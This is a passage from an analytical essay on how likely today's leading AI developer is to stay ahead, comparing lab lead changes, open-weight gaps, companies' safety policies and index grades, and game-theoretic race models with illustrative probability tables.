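| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 5.7 months | 6.6 months |
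| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 months | 0.5 months |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.4 months | 0.8 months |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.7 months | 5.9 months |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.7 months | At least 2.8 months |

First place changed hands nine times in just under three and a half years, and the new leader was typically about two months ahead. Individual models held first place for even less time. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but Epoch AI found that the models after it led for a median of about seven weeks.

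Even so, OpenAI led for 80% of the period. It lost the lead five times and regained it within three months the first four times.

Some of these changes are too small to be sure of. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each model's 90% confidence interval is about six points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in an earlier version of the index, and the order reversed when Epoch AI recalculated the scores with newer results.

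The lead has probably passed to another company again since September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The data-visualisation group Globaia, using a later version of Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4.

### What public rankings leave out

A ranking of released models covers only the models that companies have chosen to sell. Google first led in spring 2025, but it may have been ahead only among models the public could use, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and didn't release it until April.

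Something similar happened a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It led its nearest rival in the index by 5.8 points, or about five months of progress. But the ranking doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that same month. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were already using that model to find and fix software bugs before its public release. Only 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Anthropic passed it with Fable 5, so much of the five-month lead may never have existed.

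Public models can be hard to test too. Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't readily tell when a weaker model was answering under the same name.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. An AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else could therefore start the critical period without ranking first.

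### How far behind the others are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, so these models show how quickly the frontier's abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so three months is also the latest estimate of how far China's developers are behind.

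The gap depends on what is being tested. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public test data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks makers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively. If the gap is still nearly twice as large on private tests, Raschka's three-month gap would become five or six months.

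A model that is several months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser.

The gap also changes a lot over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka does. On that index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, later fell as low as 2.2 months, and was 3.4 months in mid-2026. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

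Part of this movement comes from the timing of releases. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it matched a level American developers had first reached 4.4 months earlier. By 1 September no Chinese developer had released anything better, so the gap had grown to almost six months. The gap grows daily until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly, so an estimate of it made just after a big Chinese release will look unusually small.

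### DeepSeek R1

The best-known of these drops came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. Seven months earlier, China's best model still scored slightly below GPT-4, which was then almost 15 months old. OpenAI then advanced the state of the art with its own reasoning models, releasing o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December.

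On 26 December, DeepSeek's best model was V3, which scored 9.5 points below o1. At 14 points a year, that is about eight months of progress. R1 came out 25 days later and scored 3 points below o1, or two and a half months of progress.

Measured by release dates, the gap was between one and four months, because R1 scored higher than o1-mini, released four months earlier, but lower than o1, released 34 days earlier. Epoch AI estimates the smallest gap between the two countries at four months, roughly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

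So a rival can close most of an eight-month gap in less than a month, at least on benchmarks. DeepSeek must have been working on R1 for much longer than 25 days, but outsiders who judged the company by its released models would have had little warning.

The episode also shows how quickly a gap can reopen. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and DeepSeek's update to R1 in May still scored slightly below o1. No Chinese model passed o1 until July, seven months after o1's release, and none passed o3 until January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

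### The chance that a lead survives

A simple model turns the record into a forecast. Suppose rivals overtake the leader *h* times a year on average, and the chance is the same every day. Divide *t* years into *n* short stretches. The leader has a chance of 1 − ht/n of getting through each stretch, and (1 − ht/n)^n of getting through all of them. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

P(no rival has overtaken the leader) = e^(−ht)

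If *h* is 0.5, or one change every two years, the leader has a 61% chance of still leading a year later. But nine changes in just under three and a half years give a rate of about 2.6 a year. Globaia's 12 changes give about 3.2 a year, if its count runs to the start of December.

| Time from now | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 2.6 | *h* = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 52% | 45% |
| 6 months | 78% | 27% | 20% |
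| 1 year | 61% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 years | 22% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 years | Under 1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

At the observed rates, then, Anthropic would probably lose first place within a few months, and almost certainly within three years.

The formula gives the chance of an unbroken lead, however, and a developer only needs to be in front at the right time. OpenAI's record shows how much this matters. To allow for returns, let *a* be the rate at which a company loses first place when it has it, and *b* the rate at which it takes first place when it doesn't. The chance that today's leader is in front after *t* years, whatever happened in between, is

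P(in front) = s + (1 − s)e^(−(a + b)t), where s = b/(a + b)

By September, Anthropic had led for a total of about seven months and lost the lead twice, so *a* is about 3.5. It had been behind for a total of 2.9 years and taken the lead three times, so *b* is about 1. At these rates, its chance of leading is 31% in six months, 24% in a year and 23% in the long run.

The same method gives OpenAI about a 77% chance of leading in the long run. It gives almost no chance to Google, which has twice taken first place, or to any newcomer, so these figures are very rough. The long-run figures also assume that the same companies will compete under the same conditions for years, which Ord doubts.

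The answer also depends on how large a lead must be to count. In the data up to September, no rival ever led OpenAI by three points or more, which is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. If a challenger needed a lead that large to take first place, OpenAI would have led the whole time. Seeing no changes of leader in three and a half years is compatible with a rate of 0.5 changes a year, or even zero.

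Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they suit different arguments. If a lead of a few weeks could be decisive, the higher rates apply, and nobody can say which company will have that lead. If only a lead of many months would matter, the bigger problem is that the companies are so close that none may have one.

The rate at which companies overtake one another could also change once AI does most AI research. If every leading company worked ten times as fast, the lead might change ten times as often, but if only the leader sped up, its rivals might never overtake it. The record of past lead changes comes from a period when neither had happened, so it can't show which is more likely.

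### What could make a lead last

America has far more computing power than China, which is the usual reason to expect its lead to last. But a larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 100 times as much computing power to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet Grok 3 scored slightly lower. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason, and the better method made up for the smaller run. These estimates leave out the chips companies use for experiments, and those chips would matter more if AI did the research.

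Meta fell behind despite having plenty of money and chips, which is another reason not to rely on resources to predict who will lead. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind the best model in the index. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick the following April, the gap was almost 12 points, or about ten months of progress.

Revenue can help a leader stay ahead by paying for more chips and staff. The newsletter Interconnects argues that many customers still pay for the most intelligent model, even though open models keep improving and cost far less. The best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". This is a reason to expect closed models as a group to stay ahead of open ones. It is a weaker reason to expect any one closed-model company to stay ahead of the others, since customers can switch to whichever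 has the better model.

Automated research could protect a lead much better, but only if the leader automates its research well before its rivals do. If OpenAI's internal models are only weeks behind Anthropic's, both companies could reach that point at nearly the same time.

A company that withholds its best model stops rivals from using it or distilling it, which means training their own models on its outputs. But the company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, so the more it relies on revenue to pay for chips, the harder it is to withhold its best one. It might sell a weaker version instead, but its public ranking would then be an even worse measure of how far ahead it is.

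### What could erode it

Distillation is one of several ways to catch up without repeating all of the leader's work. A rival can also steal the model or the methods behind it, and Christiano's account of recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests this would not be very hard. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A public release also shows that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, other companies knew training a model to reason was worth the effort, even though OpenAI hadn't explained how to do it.

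Companies already close behind gain most from all this, because they have the chips and staff to use what they learn. That may be why first place has changed hands so often without going to a newcomer. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held it since March 2023. It is therefore much safer to predict that one of these three will lead in a year than to predict that Anthropic will.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, estimates how the likely leader depends on when AI fully automates AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's American front-runners will very likely build transformative AI. If it takes until 2035, America will probably still be in front, but other companies or a government project could plausibly have overtaken today's leaders, and there is a substantial chance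 that China will be ahead. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

This helps people who only want an American company to win. A short timeline isn't enough for someone who wants a particular company to win, because even if Lifland and colleagues are right that a SAR will arrive in 2027, first place could change hands two or three times before then at the observed rate.

### A new method from a small group

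All of these estimates assume that the decisive AI will come from methods like today's. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that researchers will eventually discover. He thinks large language models will never become superintelligent.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. One basic design, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, lets people learn to farm, do science and run companies, although evolution didn't prepare them for most of these tasks. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that companies are compensating with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

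If he is right, most of the advantages of today's leaders would matter little. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train an AI of human ability. Once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. He expects that step to take between zero and two years. At the low end, the first training run to produce an impressive AI could produce a superintelligent one.

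The takeoff would be sudden even if AI did none of the research, because so little research would remain. The group that made the discovery might reach superintelligence before releasing a product, and so never appear in a public ranking. If the method became known, Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential, but points to a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, a maths problem that had gone unsolved despite a $1 million prize. That comparison now supports him less, because AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

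Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, they are already much more than that. Language models could reach superintelligence before anyone finds his new method, or they could find the method themselves. In either case, the companies with the best language models would have a large advantage.

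Byrnes replies that it wouldn't matter much to him if language models found the new method, because he is concerned with the danger that comes afterwards. But it matters a lot for who leads. A company whose language models found the method could keep it secret and might have a head start on everyone. If an academic found it and published it, every company's head start could disappear within weeks.

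Byrnes put the arrival of AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away, so his scenario is mostly a reason to distrust today's ranking over longer periods. Someone who gives the scenario a 20% chance, and thinks it would leave today's leaders with no advantage, would cut any estimate of their chance of staying ahead by about a fifth. Anthropic's chance of leading would fall from 24% to about 19%, if the other assumptions behind that estimate held for that long.

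## Whether a more careful leader changes the outcome

Claim (d) is that today's three front-runners would use a lead differently. If they wouldn't, it doesn't matter which of them is ahead when AI begins to do most AI research. The evidence on this claim comes from the developers' conduct and promises, and from economists' models of how competition affects safety.

### How far developers differ

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0, and a company's overall score is its average across the six areas. The table shows seven of the companies and four of the areas.

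| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |

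"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI at or above human ability, its monitoring of the AI it uses internally, and its safety research. This is the area closest to claim (d), and Anthropic and OpenAI got the same poor grade in it. Anthropic's overall advantage of 0.38 points over OpenAI comes mostly from other areas, above all governance, where it is a full grade ahead. So the index gives good reason to prefer Anthropic to xAI, but only weak reason to prefer it to OpenAI, the more realistic alternative.

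Even these small differences may partly reflect how much each company publishes. The institute relied mainly on public documents and couldn't verify what companies said about themselves, and only five of the nine answered its survey. It also couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. That is a serious gap if Christiano is right that unsophisticated intruders recently got deep into both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades. The institute isn't neutral either, since it organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and uses whether a company endorsed it as one of its indicators.

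Anthropic also came first in the previous edition, from December 2025, but xAI has since fallen from fourth place to seventh. Someone who had backed xAI for its safety practices would have had to reconsider within months.

A company's actions when safety costs it money are better evidence of how careful it is than its documents, but there are few examples. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. This is some evidence that its limits are real. But the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use didn't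 cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy tying the precautions it must take to its models' abilities. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised, regardless of what rivals did, not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The changelog in the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), records how the policy changed.

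| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first version |
| October 2024 | It replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from dangerous, and allows six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three |
| March 2025 | It drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | It stops requiring its next security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders |
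| February 2026 | It ends the unconditional promise to stop, and introduces regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | It lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | It narrows its definition of dramatic acceleration, and must now disclose when it redacts a risk report |

Some changes strengthened the policy. Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's risks than they could in 2023, and the trust has gained some power. But these changes mostly concern what Anthropic must reveal or who reviews it, while the biggest change removed a limit on what it may build. Anthropic defended the May 2025 change by arguing that the dangers in question didn't justify defending against insiders, but the timing was awkward, because the change came eight days before Anthropic released the first model to which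 the standard applied.

Anthropic says it ended the promise because one company can't control the total risk. It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of problems it expected, before the promise had forced it to stop.

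*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company had bound itself had misread the policy. The paper also says that one of the original aims was to make companies work urgently on safety, because they couldn't train the next model until the precautions were ready. Anthropic's "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" put less pressure on the company, because missing one doesn't stop it from training a model.

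GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't help the case for a careful leader. If the developer with the best grades wouldn't have kept a promise to stop even if its competitors continued, people shouldn't count on any developer to keep one.

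### When Anthropic would still delay

The July 2026 version still includes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
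| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of the first two promises applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. As far as the public can tell, neither applies in December 2026 either. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. No company's existential safety is graded above D+, so strong evidence that every competitor has the risk contained would be hard to find. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it would decide those using its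 own judgement at the time.

Claim (d) therefore depends partly on claim (c). Anthropic's policy requires it to be more careful than its competitors only if it is well ahead of them. If its lead is a few weeks at the critical period, its supporters have to rely on its leaders to choose caution under pressure.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two parts, and crossing either is enough. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", the AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress described earlier. An expected doubling counts, even if Anthropic hasn't observed one yet. Anthropic must have sustained the old pace over at least three generations of models, and further acceleration must seem likely.

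Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the overall pace might never increase.

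*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, eight days after saying that it "may imminently meet" it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and it doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, released that week, had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic hasn't published them.

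Anthropic also told investors in the filings that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and later added that this had already occurred. A developer that plans to slow down at the right moment and use its lead for safety work could therefore use up part of that lead without knowing it.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to pause. The company plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of how its models behave, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble. An outside reviewer has to examine its risk reports. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. It says each developer should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state's spies couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that none of its own employees, including the chief executive,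 could cause one either. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Commercial pressure makes a voluntary pause less likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If Anthropic believes this, achieving recursive self-improvement would be a commercial success as well as a warning.

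Anthropic's ownership structure gives it some protection from investors. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This would make it easier for the company to accept lower profits for safety. But it doesn't address Anthropic's stated reason for changing the policy, which was that other companies would carry on. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

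### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind made its precautions depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In February 2025, it revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* to say that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

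These conditions are reasonable for each company individually, because its strict safeguards achieve less if everyone already has access to another company's dangerous system. But together they mean that one careless developer could give all the others a reason to lower their standards. The least careful developer near the front might then have the most influence over everyone's safety, whoever is in the lead.

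The Future of Life Institute reports that all three leading companies and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, says that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The three leading companies have also said they would support a slowdown or pause only if others stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none has committed to go first.

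The differences between the leaders have narrowed where competition is strongest. Anthropic still publishes more and has stronger governance, but like the others it won't promise to stop while a close rival continues. Its conduct is also mixed. Chan and Huamani noted that METR was at Anthropic when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

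### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

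A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which of them wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore cut corners and overtake if

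s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader can keep its place with a safety level of up to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the follower's enmity. If the enmity is 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 can reach 80% safety, while one ahead by 0.2 can reach only 20%.

If neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses a level of μ/(2*e*). When μ and *e* are both 1, that level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams then learn how far apart their capabilities are, the chance rises to 80% for a gap of 0.2 and falls to 20% for a gap of 0.8. Small gaps are more common than large ones, so on average the information makes a disaster more likely.

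In the version where each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e). The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the three formulas with μ = 1.

| What the two teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Disaster is least likely in both columns when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. But if a team already knows its own capability, learning its rival's too can reduce the danger. When enmity is moderate, this knowledge lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%, because a team that finds itself far behind has little reason to take risks.

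Extra teams raise the chance of disaster. In the version without any information, *n* teams each choose a safety level of μ/(*ne*), where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four.

The model's structure is more useful than these percentages, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows how much speed a real company gives up for a given amount of safety. In Δ/e, *e* is the follower's enmity, and the leader's own attitude doesn't appear. However careful the leader is, it can't be safer than its lead allows without being overtaken. But it can be much safer if the follower's enmity is lower. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can reach 80% safety if the follower's enmity is 0.25, compared with 20% if it is 1. The model therefore gives some support to promises like the one in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful project.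 It also gives people who want a safe leader some reason to care who is in second place.

Supporters of a careful leader can object that every team in the model faces the same trade-off between speed and safety. A company that has done more safety research may lose less time making its AI safer. If so, the careful company has an advantage that doesn't depend on its willingness to fall behind. The model also leaves out agreements, which might let teams slow down together.

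### When information helps

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, also examines the role of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. The 2023 model lets the result depend partly on luck and varies how much a small advantage improves a team's chance of winning.

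They found that competitors have less reason to cut corners when they learn that they are far apart, and more reason when they learn that they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, so information isn't always a hazard. They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

The more decisive people expect a small lead to be in a fast takeoff, the more reason they have to care who is ahead. But that expectation also gives every competitor more reason to take risks to get ahead, so if developers share it, the leader can end up less safe.

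The result also bears on what companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures on how well their models predict text, as part of a discussion about limiting the pace of progress. Figures showing that the two companies are nearly level could encourage each to go faster. But companies can't verify a joint slowdown without sharing information, so withholding it would rule out such agreements, which the theoretical models omit. Public rankings already show that the leaders are close, so the companies would know this even if they withheld the figures.

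### The critical number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the firms spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Each firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

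Firms can have reason to race to build AGI even when the expected value of winning is negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, a disaster is worth −20 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Building AGI then has an expected value of −5, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it otherwise, staying out has an expected value of −10. Each firm would therefore rather win the race than let a rival win, although all of them would be better off if nobody built it.

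In this situation, it is true that "AI is coming regardless", but that is a bad reason to be pleased about joining the race. A careful entrant might still do good if it lowered the chance of disaster enough. In the example, if it replaced a rival and reduced the chance from 50% to 30%, the expected loss from a disaster would fall from 10 to 6. If it joined without replacing anyone, and the added competition raised the chance to 60%, the expected loss would rise to 12.

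Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and the entry of a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but makes it more dangerous on one side of the critical number of firms and less dangerous on the other. Counting firms isn't enough to tell which side the industry is on, because the critical number depends on how likely they think a disaster is and how much they would gain by winning.

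The model assumes a fixed pool of resources, but a new company like Anthropic can attract money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Some of that money would have gone to its competitors if Anthropic didn't exist, but probably not all of it, so its entry may have sped up the race more than the model implies.

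### Three companies founded for safety

In an older post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observed that people worried about AI safety had started the best AI companies. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Alexander speculated that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one safety-minded team that could check its work without rushing. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said it might be best to pause as superintelligence approached, so that people could analyse the systems in detail.

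Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the hope that a single team would develop AI didn't last. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They launched OpenAI with several others that December. Alexander thinks its creation probably started a race with DeepMind. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic as a more safety-conscious alternative. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

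On one reading, the founders' good intentions made the race worse. Each group distrusted the leading company, concluded that AI was coming anyway and added another competitor. In the simplest version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each new team makes disaster more likely even if it is no more reckless than the others. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then attracted far more money and forced Google to respond. Careful founders also don't guarantee a careful company. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he feared AI, but his own company, xAI, now has a grade of F.

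These companies may instead have improved the industry's habits. The three that Alexander named still have the highest grades in the index, and Anthropic, the youngest, has the best. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar plans. It is hard to know how much of this was due to Anthropic's example, since governments were also pressing for such plans. But a company with no frontier models would probably have had less influence on its competitors.

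Alexander also argued that if the safety-minded companies had stayed out, the companies just behind them would have taken the lead. He compared OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook building it in 2044, using invented dates. He expected Facebook to care less about safety, and its grade in the index suggests he was right. But he conceded that a longer delay might be better than a careful leader, because researchers could learn much more about alignment in 30 extra years than in four.

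That comparison is less favourable today to any one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the lead would pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, not to Meta or xAI. Anthropic's supporters therefore need to show that it is much more careful than its nearest competitors, but their scores on the index differ only modestly. They have a stronger case for the three companies as a group, because Google DeepMind's score is further from Meta's than from Anthropic's.

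Whether the better habits survive may depend on how far governments turn them into law. Other companies copied Anthropic's policy when it was strict, and GovAI worries that they will now use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Competition erodes legal duties less easily than voluntary commitments, because the law binds careless developers too. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws. But none of these laws requires a developer to stop when a rival won't, a promise the leading companies have all given up.

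## How to weigh the choice of leader under wide uncertainty

The 41% chance given earlier for all four claims being true assumes they are independent, but an early arrival would make both a fast takeoff and a lasting lead more likely. Calculating the chance separately for each possible arrival date can account for this.

### Combining the claims

The chance that claims (a), (b) and (c) are all true is a sum over the dates when the critical period could begin. Each date adds the probability that the period begins then, multiplied by the chance that takeoff is fast enough for a lead to matter and by the chance that today's leader is still in front.

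The inputs in this example are illustrative. The last is based on rivals overtaking the leader once every two years on average, much less often than they have since 2023.

| Critical period begins | Probability | Takeoff fast enough | Today's leader still in front | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 30% | 50% | 61% | 9.2% |
| In 5 years | 35% | 30% | 8% | 0.8% |
| In 15 years | 35% | 15% | About 0 | About 0 |
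| Total | 100% | | | 10% |

More than 90% of the total comes from the first row. Arrival in 15 years is more likely than arrival in one year, but it adds almost nothing to the total because the chance of a lead lasting that long without interruption is less than one in a thousand.

Averaging each column before multiplying would give too low a total. Across the three dates, takeoff has on average a 31% chance of being fast enough and the leader has a 21% chance of still being in front, which multiply to 6.5%. The correct total is about one and a half times that, because both chances are highest in the same row.

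The next table changes one set of inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Total | Share from arrival in 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 92% |
| Arrival in 1 year gets 60%, the later dates 20% each | 19% | 97% |
| Arrival in 1 year gets 5%, the later dates 35% and 60% | 2.4% | 64% |
| Takeoff is less likely to be fast enough (20%, 12%, 6%) | 4% | 92% |
| Rivals overtake the leader 2.6 times a year | 1% | Almost all |
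| The leader can lose first place and regain it (24%, 23%, 23%) | 7% | 50% |

The 60% is near the top of the range Lifland and colleagues gave in November for TED-AI before 2028, and the 5% is close to what Ord would have said in March. The difference between those two forecasts alone changes the total by a factor of eight.

The last row is the only one in which half of the total comes from later dates, but it gives little reason to act now. If a company can fall behind and recover several times before the critical period, help it receives in 2026 will have little effect on its position in 2041.

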